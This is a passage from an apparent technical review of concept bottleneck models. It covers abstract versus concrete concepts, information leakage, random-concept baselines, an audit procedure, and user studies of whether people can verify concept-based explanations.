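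The models did much better when the question named a dimension. When asked to rate how strongly a noun relates to emotion, visual form or sound, the best model gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. A prompt that asks separately what someone would see, hear and feel in an urgent situation may therefore work better than one that asks for "features of urgency". Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test prompts for visible signs, so people should still review the answers and add to them.

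### Keeping the word above its evidence

A builder can also keep the abstract word and show the signs it is based on. *CBVLM* (2025) asks a model that reads images and text about each sign separately, for example whether the pigment network is absent, typical or atypical. One task in *DermoGPT* (2026) requires the model to fill in all seven checklist signs before any reasoning and then describe the mole in a paragraph.

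A model that lists the signs first can still use the rest of the image to decide what follows. A CBM can prevent this by computing "suspicious" from the signs alone. The word then adds no information beyond the signs, but it gives the reader a convenient name for their total. The score also misses anything the list leaves out, so a melanoma with none of the listed signs gets a low score for "suspicious".

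Giving "suspicious" its own detector could fill some of those gaps, but the explanations may then be wrong. A user would see "suspicious, 0.9" above a list of signs that didn't produce the 0.9. A builder who wants both the detector and the signs can show the total from the signs next to the detector's score. If the signs add up to 1 point and the detector's score is 0.9, the user at least learns that the signs don't explain the score.

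Data for this option is scarce. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti list one set of 1,124 photographs of politicians, labeled for nine kinds of persuasive intent, such as making someone look trustworthy, and for 15 types of lower-level feature. They also argue that abstract concepts probably need systems that add explicit knowledge or intermediate features to a neural network, since half of the systems they examined closely do so. But their own figures don't show a benefit, since on a dataset of advertisements one system with such additions scored 0.15 and one without them scored 0.16. A layer of signs is worth adding because people can check the signs, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

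### Defining the concept by examples

Colamonaco and colleagues' model defines each concept by pictures instead of words. It first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the lips. It then compares each part with a set of prototypes, which are example image parts, and gives prototype j the share

qⱼ = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σ exp(sim(z, eₖ))

where z is the vector for the part, eⱼ is the vector for the prototype, and sim measures their similarity. The sum runs over all the prototypes, so the shares add up to 1. Each prototype has its own probability for every concept, and the model averages these probabilities using the shares. Suppose the hair in a photograph has a share of 0.8 for a prototype whose probability of "blond hair" is 0.95, and 0.2 for one whose probability is 0.10. The score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, which the model rounds to "yes" before computing the label.

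Halfway through training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. A user can then read a table of these parts and their concepts to see what the model identifies as blond hair.

The user can also correct the table. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s and 4s in a set of handwritten digits, so the model learned some prototypes with the wrong label. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Each correction applies to all later images, as editing a description does in PEEB.

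The table can get long, with 120 prototypes for faces and 350 for birds. Concept accuracy on faces was also lower, at 78.5% against 81.3% for a standard CBM. Colamonaco and colleagues themselves judged that the pictures match the concepts, and they used only concepts with a visible basis, such as hair colour and object shape.

A prototype would be more ambiguous for a painting's mood. If the example for "melancholy" is a lone figure under a grey sky, a user can't tell whether the figure or the sky matters, and a cheerful harbour scene on a cloudy day might match it. Tater and colleagues' results also suggest that an abstract word would need many prototypes, because its images rarely resemble one another. Examples may be more useful before training, as a guide for annotators. If two annotators disagree about whether a painting is melancholy, they find out early that they mean different things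 by the word.

### The case for abstract concepts

Experts often reason with the abstract concept directly, and a list of signs doesn't always improve on their judgement. In their review, Pham, Chan and colleagues describe a study in which 175 readers judged 677 moles and melanomas on palms and soles. A checklist made for these areas caught 92.5% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 65.0% of the harmless moles, but it did no better than the readers' unaided recognition of patterns. They also credit much of the progress in dermoscopy to turning overall impressions into observable features, which helps with teaching and gives doctors common terms, so a list of signs can be useful even when it doesn't make experts more accurate.

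One abstract concept can also replace many concrete ones. A user can correct the concept "urgent" once instead of checking a dozen phrases, provided users agree on what it means.

A list of signs can also prevent an expert from expressing what they know. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is dangerous but finds only one minor sign. To raise the total to 3, they would have to mark signs they don't see. It would be better to let them overrule the label openly. Adding "looks malignant" to the vocabulary would have almost the same effect, but it would present the expert's decision as evidence for that decision.

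### Choosing an option for "urgent"

Suppose a housing association wants a classifier that sends tenants' messages to billing, ordinary repairs or emergency repairs. Concepts that name parts of a building, such as "socket" and "ceiling", don't distinguish emergency repairs from ordinary ones, so someone proposes the concept "urgent".

Staff should first decide whether "urgent" refers to a message's tone or to the danger it describes. One tenant writes "URGENT!!! Third time of asking!" about the paint in a hallway, while another asks politely whether somebody could look at a socket that has been sparking since Tuesday. A phishing filter might need to detect the tone, because phishing emails often press people to act quickly, but the repair teams need to know about the danger.

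| Option | What it means here | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the concept | Use only words for the thing that needs repair | A loose socket and a sparking one go to the same team |
| Replace it with signs | "sparks or smoke", "smell of gas", "water near electrics" | The list misses dangers that nobody thought of |
| Keep it above the signs | "urgent", computed from the signs | It has the same gaps, and the word suggests tone |
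| Define it by examples | Past messages that staff agree were emergencies | A new message may share the wording but not the danger |

Signs are the best starting point because staff can check them against the text. The outlining test also works for messages, where readers highlight the words that decide the label. Two staff members can label 100 messages for each sign and for "urgent", and the builders can compare the kappas. If "urgent" has a low kappa and the signs have high ones, the word does not belong in the vocabulary, but the example messages can still go into the instructions for annotators.

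To cover unlisted dangers, the builders can add an entry called "other danger". Only staff can set it, and they must highlight the sentence that worries them. This keeps some of the flexibility of the abstract word but requires evidence each time.

Testing then shows whether the list is good enough. Suppose the model sends 80 of 1,000 test messages to the wrong team, and staff enter the correct values for every listed sign in those 80. If 50 then go to the right team, the detector misread the signs in those messages and needs better training. The other 30 still go to the wrong team even with every listed sign correct. Staff find that 18 of these describe a danger missing from the list, such as a bulging ceiling, so the model's builders add a sign for it. For the last 12, staff disagree about which team should go. The association must decide what it counts as an emergency before any choice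 of concepts can resolve those.

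## Checking that the model uses the concepts as they are named

Staff at the housing association may agree perfectly on what "sparks or smoke" means, but the concept detector may have learned to respond to the word "socket". The same can happen with any concept, however easy it is to see. Naming a concept "tail" doesn't ensure that the detector responds to the tail in a photograph, or that the label predictor uses only the information about the tail in the score.

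### How a correct score can give away the label

Suppose a detector scores "tail" at about 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for cats. All the animals have tails, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the detector is always right. But the label predictor receives the scores themselves, so it can learn to output "dog" above 0.8 and "cat" below. The labels are then correct, but the explanation for each is that the animal has a tail, which doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

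This kind of information leakage also spoils interventions. If a user sees that a cat has a tail and raises the tail score from 0.7 to 1, the model changes its label to "dog", even though the correction was accurate.

Such a gap can appear even if the detector isn't trained on the class labels. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using points on a plane. The concept is whether a point lies above a dividing line. This doesn't help to predict the point's class, because each side has equal numbers of class A and class B points. But on both sides, the class B points tend to lie higher. The detector's score rises with height, so it reflects how far a point is from the line as well as which side it is on. A label predictor given these scores was 86% accurate, while one given only yes or no was 50% accurate.

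Yes/no values also discard information about the detector's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues therefore run the detector many times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, convert each result to yes or no, and pass on the share of yes results. On the same points, accuracy stayed at 50%. In another dataset, all the points of one class lay where the concept was impossible to determine, and this method gave 95% accuracy, against 52% for a single yes/no value. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a success, but someone checking the explanation might not, because the label then depends on the detector's uncertainty, which the name "tail" doesn't express.

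### Concepts with no bearing on the task

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a label predictor that relied on what the names mean would have had to guess. Their predictor was right 69% of the time. They had trained the detector before the label predictor, so sequential training doesn't prevent leakage. In a similar experiment, Lockhart and colleagues got 67% accuracy with graded scores and 51% with yes/no values.

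The model succeeded because some digits look more like a 4 than others. The score for "is a 4" roughly followed the direction in which the images vary most, and an image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concepts with no meaning. Each was a random plane dividing the space of pixel values into a "yes" side and a "no" side. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table shows accuracy in percent.

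| Random concepts | Yes/no values | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. Graded scores carried more information at every size, but 100 meaningless yes/no values still gave 78%, so a hard CBM can leak too.

Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks something the task needs. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, and the CBM had concepts for only two of them. The third fact decides the label whenever those two differ, so someone who knew only those two facts would be right 75% of the time. The jointly trained model was over 90% accurate because its two scores also contained information about the third fact. Similarly, a bird classifier with no concept for beak shape could encode beak shape in its score for "red crown".

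Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays by training models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. Predicting severity from the concept's true value gave typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single score had evidently become an estimate of severity rather than of the concept it was named for. Independent training mostly avoided this, with errors of 0.58 to 0.79.

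Sinha and Zhang describe another remedy, a "side-channel" that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. It lets the label predictor use the image as well as the concepts, so the concept scores no longer have to encode information that the vocabulary lacks. Tapli and colleagues object that this undermines the explanation, because the label no longer depends on the concepts alone.

### Whether detectors look at the right part of the image

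A detector can also be accurate while relying on the wrong part of the photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues examined CUB models with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affected a score. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg, even in photographs where the model had scored the concept correctly. Independent training did not fix this. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye often influenced the scores for other parts, and that models could score a beak's length when the beak was not visible.

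CUB's species labels encourage this, because any part of the bird that gives away the species will do.

Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. Covering part of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman and colleagues masked the region that contained a concept, and Sinha and Zhang report that the models still gave values for the hidden concept. A CBM has to output some number, so the size of the value matters. If the detector for "red crown" relied on the crown, covering it should move the score towards the share of all birds that have a red crown, so a score that stays at 0.95 must come from other evidence.

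Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the labels caused the problem, rather than the architecture. They generated images of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. They then used a saliency method to measure what share of the evidence for each card came from that card in the image. If the evidence were spread evenly across the three cards, the share would be a third.

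When the cards appeared in many combinations, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%. In another version, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards, and most detectors relied on the wrong cards. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so a detector could use either card to predict both. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand, with different cards in each, and its detector did rely on the right card. Concept accuracy did not reveal these problems, since it was 99.99% in the version with fixed hands, slightly higher than in the others.

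Results were weaker for chest x-rays. Furby and colleagues compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists and found that, even for the best concept, less than 40% of the evidence lay inside the outline on average. Labelling x-rays individually still helped, since the maps for different concepts looked almost identical when every image in a class had the same labels. Accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts therefore help a detector find the right region, but don't guarantee that it will.

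A detector can also respond to the wrong property of the right region, such as the crown's shape instead of its colour. A stricter test uses the outlines that viewers drew when testing the vocabulary to edit the crown and the background separately. The score for "red crown" should fall when only the crown is recoloured black and stay about the same when only the background is replaced.

### Why random words classify so well

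If a classifier depends on the meaning of its vocabulary, replacing the words with nonsense should greatly reduce its accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which this didn't happen. An Yan and colleagues found that, as vocabularies grew, randomly selected concepts approached the accuracy of carefully chosen ones. In the WaffleCLIP study, Roth and colleagues found that random words and characters worked about as well as meaningful text when CLIP classified images without further training. Unlike CLIP in that study, a CBM learns how to weight its concepts.

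Tapli and colleagues tested CBMs with two useless vocabularies. One contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "jurisprudential", and the other contained random strings such as "yeoxs". A CBM using either vocabulary was more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes.

The explanation is geometric. An image encoder describes each photograph with d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A concept's score measures how far the point lies along one direction. Suppose there are only two coordinates, u and v, and that cats and dogs differ only in u. The score for "magistrate" happens to be u + v, and the score for "yeoxs" happens to be u − v. Neither word has anything to do with cats, but

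½ (u + v) + ½ (u − v) = u

so a label predictor that gives each score a weight of ½ recovers exactly what it needs. Two different directions are enough to locate any point on a plane, and d independent directions are enough in d dimensions.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a bound for shorter lists. Suppose k concepts have random directions, and a label predictor tries to reproduce a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs with weights w. Its average squared error E(k) satisfies

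E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added. With d = 1,024, a list of 512 random concepts halves it and a list of 1,024 brings it to zero. Many published vocabularies are longer than that.

The proof assumes that the detector only multiplies and adds, as in the label-free CBM. If z is the image vector and A and B are tables of weights, the concept scores are Az and the class totals are B(Az), which equals (BA)z. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. This is true of long concept lists, but 20 scores can't preserve everything in 1,024 numbers, so the conclusion is too strong for short lists.

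They fix this by adding a non-linear step to the detector. It sets negative intermediate values to zero, so the two tables no longer combine into one. Replacing the relevant concepts with nonsense words then reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points, which shows that the vocabulary had started to matter. But the model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate, so the one with nonsense words must still have been about 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

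In a comparison on the same 100 classes, the non-linear step lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the label predictor to imitate an unrestricted classifier raised it to 85.6%, but Tapli and colleagues say that such models still need testing for leakage.

### Measuring a vocabulary's fit before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a useless vocabulary before training a CBM on it. If a vocabulary fits the images, a few of its concepts should match each photograph much better than the others. They score every concept against a photograph with an image-text model, standardise the scores and keep the 100 highest. A softmax turns these into shares, and the measure is their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, ln 100 (about 4.605), when all 100 match equally well. The table shows average entropy with CLIP and with SAIL,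 another image-text model. The relevant concepts are GPT-3's phrases for ImageNet and the annotated attributes for CUB.

| Vocabulary | ImageNet, SAIL | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to about 39 concepts that match equally well, and 4.504 to about 90. With SAIL, the measure clearly separates relevant concepts from Roman law concepts on ImageNet. With CLIP, the two are level on ImageNet, and on CUB the Roman law concepts score better than the birds' own attributes. Tapli and colleagues' figures for CLIP therefore contradict their claim that relevant concepts have the lowest entropy across all datasets and models. Because so many CBMs rely on CLIP, a builder can't assume that the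 measure will work with their model.

Low entropy also isn't evidence that people can check the concepts. A list of class names should have very low entropy, because one name would fit each photograph much better than the rest.

Using the measure to remove individual words has had little success. Tapli and colleagues mixed CUB attributes with random strings, which made up 25% of the list, and repeatedly deleted whichever concept lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9% of the deletions, compared with 13.7% when they deleted concepts at random. The 13.7% is puzzling, because random deletion should remove about 25% random strings. If the 17.9% is right, more than four in five deleted concepts were real attributes, whereas a person reading the list would have found every random string in a few minutes.

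### Limiting how many concepts each class can use

Random concepts work by combining many small pieces of information, so limiting the number of concepts should hurt them more than meaningful ones. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5, regardless of vocabulary size. To reach a target NEC, they gradually relax a penalty on the weights until the NEC is close, then delete the smallest remaining weights.

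They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can inspect five concepts. The table shows accuracy in percent at that level. All models use the same CLIP encoder, and the random concepts are untrained directions in its space.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
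| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

VLG-CBM, their own model, has the largest lead over random concepts on every dataset and gains little from a higher limit. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30 was 88.63%, while the average for random concepts rose to 77.45%.

The limit also makes explanations more complete. Many interfaces show only the five most important concepts, even if the model uses dozens more. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class on CUB, the predicted label changed for 49% of photographs in the label-free CBM and 81% in LaBo. In VLG-CBM, which already had an NEC of 5, it changed for 0.12%.

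However, a low NEC doesn't rule out leakage. With a different image encoder on CUB, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% for the label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. That encoder had probably already learned to separate the bird species, so even a few random directions carried a lot of information about them. De Santis and colleagues' test of VLG-CBM with random words showed that concept labels that depend on the class can have the same effect.

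### Checking machine-made concept labels

The object detector that labels VLG-CBM's training photographs also helps to filter the model's vocabulary. If the detector doesn't draw a box for a phrase in any photograph, the program drops that phrase. This should remove phrases such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found in the label-free CBM's list.

The box shows where the labelling program found the concept. VLG-CBM's own detector works from a single vector for the whole photograph, so even when the training data has a correct box around a tail, whether the "tail" score depends on the tail still has to be tested.

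Labels without boxes are harder to verify. Furby and colleagues point to a bird photograph for which the label-free CBM gave the concept "long tail with white stripes", although the tail was hidden. A program extracted the labels for their chest x-rays from radiologists' reports, and when it marked a finding as uncertain, they counted the finding as present. A detector that matches such labels perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

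Before training, the builders can have people label about 100 photographs per concept, half of which the program marked as showing it. If people agree with the program on 85 of them, the true agreement rate for photographs chosen this way is probably between about 78% and 92%. The builders should count agreement separately for each half. A program that labels hidden tails as visible needs a stricter cutoff, and one that misses visible tails may need different wording.

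### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real vocabularies are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only its named concepts will make avoidable errors. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack without disrupting interventions. This requires the model to keep the information about each named concept in the part that an intervention changes, and the extra information outside it.

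To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective:

L(int) = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the detector's output with every concept value set to the true one, f is the label predictor, and L penalises wrong labels. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting the correct label when all the concepts are corrected. The label predictor has to use the corrected values, and training pushes the rest of the model to supply only the information those values lack.

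He tested this on CUB with two CBMs that used only 22 of the 112 concepts. One had 500 additional unnamed values, and the other, which was trained independently, had none.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed values | Named concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (AUC, where 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Corrections improved both models, but the leaky one stayed ahead. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01. He asks why anyone would call the second model interpretable but not the first.

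His results show that leakage does not always make interventions useless. He accepts that it sometimes does, since several leaky models barely responded to corrections until he added the new term. He also agrees that it is legitimate to worry that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, such as the background, but he treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

We can test whether a person can check an explanation, although one critic argues that objections about interpretability can't be tested because nobody has said what "interpretable" means. The leaky model got about 26 more photographs in every 100 right, and most of that lead comes from values without names. When one of those values decides between two species, a person has nothing to look for in the photograph. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't address this, because 500 small contributions can add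 up to more than five large ones.

The concept scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because he measured them against CUB's species labels, which a model can match by recognising the species. In one of his experiments, corrections improved the labels of an ordinary network trained with the new term but with no penalty for wrong concept scores. Interventions therefore test how the label predictor uses a corrected value, not whether the detector found the right thing in the photograph.

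His strongest point is that a classifier that is wrong half the time may be useless, however clear its explanations are. But the strength of this point depends on why the vocabulary is incomplete. In this experiment he had removed 90 concepts, and putting them back would be better than adding 500 unnamed values. If nobody can name what is missing, unnamed values in a separate channel are better than the same information hidden in the value for "tail". If the classifier uses a weighted sum, an interface can add up the unnamed values' contributions and show the total as "not explained by the concepts", so users can see when the named concepts didn't decide the label.

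### An audit in four steps

The tests build on one another, so their order matters. A detector that can't recognise its concept needs no test of where it looks.

1. **Detector accuracy.** Compare the scores with people's labels for individual photographs, and include photographs of the same class with and without the concept. Red and brown cardinals are a better test of "red crown" than cardinals and crows.
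2. **Location.** Cover or recolour the part that viewers outlined, then change something else. Keep the concept only if its score follows the part.
3. **A random vocabulary of equal size.** Replace the concepts with the same number of random strings and repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling. Use several random lists, because Tapli and colleagues found that results with nonsense words vary widely.
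4. **Accuracy at few concepts.** Repeat the comparison with about five concepts per class.

Random strings can't serve as concepts when people supplied the labels, because nobody has labelled the images for them. In a dataset like CUB, where all photographs of a species share the same labels, the builders can instead give each species an arbitrary list of yes and no values. A model that does just as well with these values as with the real labels must be recognising the species.

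Suppose a bird classifier with 600 concepts passes the first two steps. The table shows invented accuracies for the other two steps, including two possible outcomes for random strings.

| Concepts per species | Real concepts | Random strings, outcome A | Random strings, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Five | 74% | 31% | 73% |

Without a limit on the number of concepts, the real concepts barely beat the random ones in either outcome, so the 80% is no evidence that the vocabulary is good. In outcome A, the 43-point lead at five concepts is good evidence that the real concepts carry information that random ones don't. The builders should release the version with five concepts per species and accept the 6-point loss.

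In outcome B, five random strings do as well as five real concepts. Either the labelling program used the species to decide which concepts to mark, or the image encoder had already learned the species. The builders can find out which by labelling every concept in every photograph, regardless of species, and retraining the detectors. If the random strings then do much worse than the real concepts, the labels caused the original result. If they don't, the builders should switch to an encoder not trained on these species and repeat the comparison.

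## Testing whether people can check the explanations

The four-step audit tests the model but not the people who read its explanations, so a bird classifier can pass every step even if its users never notice a wrong label. Few studies have tested users, and those that have define success differently.

### Ratings, predictions and caught errors

A researcher could ask people three questions about the woodpecker that a model labelled "duck" because it scored "webbed feet" at 0.95. If asked how clear the explanation is, people might rate it highly, since the words are plain and ducks do have webbed feet. If shown the scores without the label and asked which label the model will choose, they would correctly answer "duck". They would need to look at the bird's feet only if asked whether the label is right.

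Many studies of concept explanations rely on ratings, including the HIL-CBM and Discover-then-Name studies. *FaCT* (2025), which explains a network's decisions through concepts the network has learned, also reports a survey, with 38 complete responses, on how interpretable people found those concepts.

People's ratings of explanations can miss effects on their performance. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), the amount of detail in an explanation affected how accurately and how fast 99 people answered, but did not significantly affect their confidence or how useful they found the explanations.

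People can also rate a model lower for something desirable. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained its judgements with snippets of similar images. Some sets of snippets showed people doing various things in the same position relative to the tracks. This should suggest that the AI had learned what makes a scene dangerous, but participants rated the AI no higher than when every snippet showed the same wrong action.

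Predicting a model's output is a more objective measure, but it doesn't guarantee that people will notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and only some people saw its weights. People could best predict the output of the two-feature model with visible weights. But in three of the four experiments, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model when it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual, so the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

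*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's prediction. By that standard, the most important measure of a concept vocabulary is how often people catch the model's errors, provided the researcher also counts how often they reject correct labels.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on CBMs, with 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs as Le Conte's sparrow or the Savannah sparrow, two similar birds. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

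Both models used six concepts, three indicating each class. The email concepts included "time pressure", "problem alert" and "operational tone", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the sparrow labels before discussing their differences.

The researchers assigned people to one of four levels of support. The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

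| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| The model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

In the email study, people given any of the three kinds of support did better than people working alone. In the sparrow study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. Neither concept group did significantly better overall than the label-only group in either study.

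People who could change concepts switched wrongly detected ones more often than correctly detected ones (22% versus 9% for emails, and 33% versus 5% for sparrows). But they left most of the errors unchanged, and more than a third of the people in each study never changed anything.

For emails, accuracy was 82% on items where a person changed at least one concept and 83% on the others, not a significant difference. For sparrows, it was 88% with a change and 79% without. This fits the view that corrections help when people can see what they are correcting.

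Subjective concepts, however, evidently helped some people reject a wrong label. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. Seeing the visible features brought no such gain on the sparrows that the model misclassified. If anything, people who saw them did worse than people who worked without the model, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

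The email result only just reached significance, and the gain was smaller and not significant in the group that could change the concepts. People with no model did about as well on these emails as people who saw the concepts, so the concepts may only have undone the harm of seeing a wrong label. The researchers also drew the misjudged items from a pool of only six emails and four sparrow photographs, so one unusual photograph could have shifted the sparrow result.

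Wrong concepts can also make people doubt a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could see but not change the concepts tended to reject more correct labels as the number of wrong concepts rose. People who could change them showed no such tendency. The two groups differed significantly, but neither trend was significant by itself.

### Why the two studies can't isolate the vocabulary

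Bogani and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that differed in more than whether the concepts were visible or subjective, so that difference alone may not explain why the sparrow corrections worked and the email corrections failed. Most people have seen many suspicious emails and few Le Conte's sparrows, so they had less reason to want help with the emails. The email task also involved reading, while the sparrow task involved looking at pictures.

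In the supplement, replacing detected concepts with the dataset's own concept values raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. Even perfect corrections would therefore have done little for that model overall, whatever words it used. For sparrows, the same substitution raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, partly because CUB assigns concept values by species.

The email detectors also missed most instances of some fairly concrete concepts. On test emails, they found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. When a user noticed such a miss, the cause was a bad detector rather than a vague word.

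Two concept names in the sparrow vocabulary did not match the CUB labels their detectors were trained on. The "crested head" detector was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector on labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck). The instructions defined a crest as a raised tuft of feathers, so people who checked for one were looking for something the detector had never learned to detect. Some of the "errors" they corrected may have come from the renaming.

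In each study, the groups that saw concepts also received teaching that the other groups didn't. Their instructions listed the six features and said which class each one indicated, for example that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. People could have used this list to identify the class without looking at what the model had detected.

People could also choose whether to change a concept. When Bogani and colleagues excluded those who never did, accuracy in the group with changeable sparrow concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. They acknowledge that the remaining people may have been more motivated, but doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement for emails.

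Their own figures weaken that argument. Compared with working alone, having changeable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.98 for sparrows and 1.65 for emails. After the exclusion, these figures rose to 2.69 and 2.04. Some of the improvement in both tasks could therefore come from motivation.

The gap between 88% and 79% is harder to explain by motivation, because it persisted among people who made at least one change, even after accounting for differences between people and between photographs. But someone who sees a bird's chest clearly is more likely both to correct "striped chest" and to name the species, so the correction may be a sign that the person understood the photograph rather than the reason they got it right.

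The sparrow study excluded 38% of the people recruited, compared with 9% in the email study. Most of those excluded from the sparrow study had failed an attention check, and 130 of the 196 who failed were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much the model helped.

### How many concepts people can handle

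Six concepts per item is far fewer than most CBMs use. Bogani and colleagues chose a small number partly because of a study by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. In that study, 125 people looked at photographs of places such as bedrooms and shops and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. The concepts were mostly visible objects like "bed" and "lamp". As people ticked them, the screen updated a weighted sum for each of four possible classes.

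The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's actual output the highest score, so any wrong prediction calculated from the ticks came from mistakes in recognising concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts and predicted the output from ten example images per class.

| Concepts listed | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people ticked | Output predicted correctly |
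|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Even with the shortest list, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts, although the concepts were things anyone can point to. Evidently, a person who can outline a lamp may still miss it in a cluttered room. Predictions made with the concepts were barely better than those made with example images, which took less time.

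Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts in each explanation, though the whole vocabulary can be larger. This limit reflects people's stated preferences. When they chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts, which supports a shorter list.

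The study doesn't show how well people catch errors, because participants never had to decide whether the model was right about a photograph, and they ticked concepts without seeing the model's values. Checking a displayed "lamp: present" could be easier than searching for lamps, or it could lead people to agree without looking.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether a model can detect its concepts as reliably as it recognises the classes they explain. They measured both with average precision, which is high when a detector ranks images that contain the concept or class above images that don't. They adjusted the scores as if every concept and class were equally rare, so that common and rare ones could be compared. The table shows the median scores.

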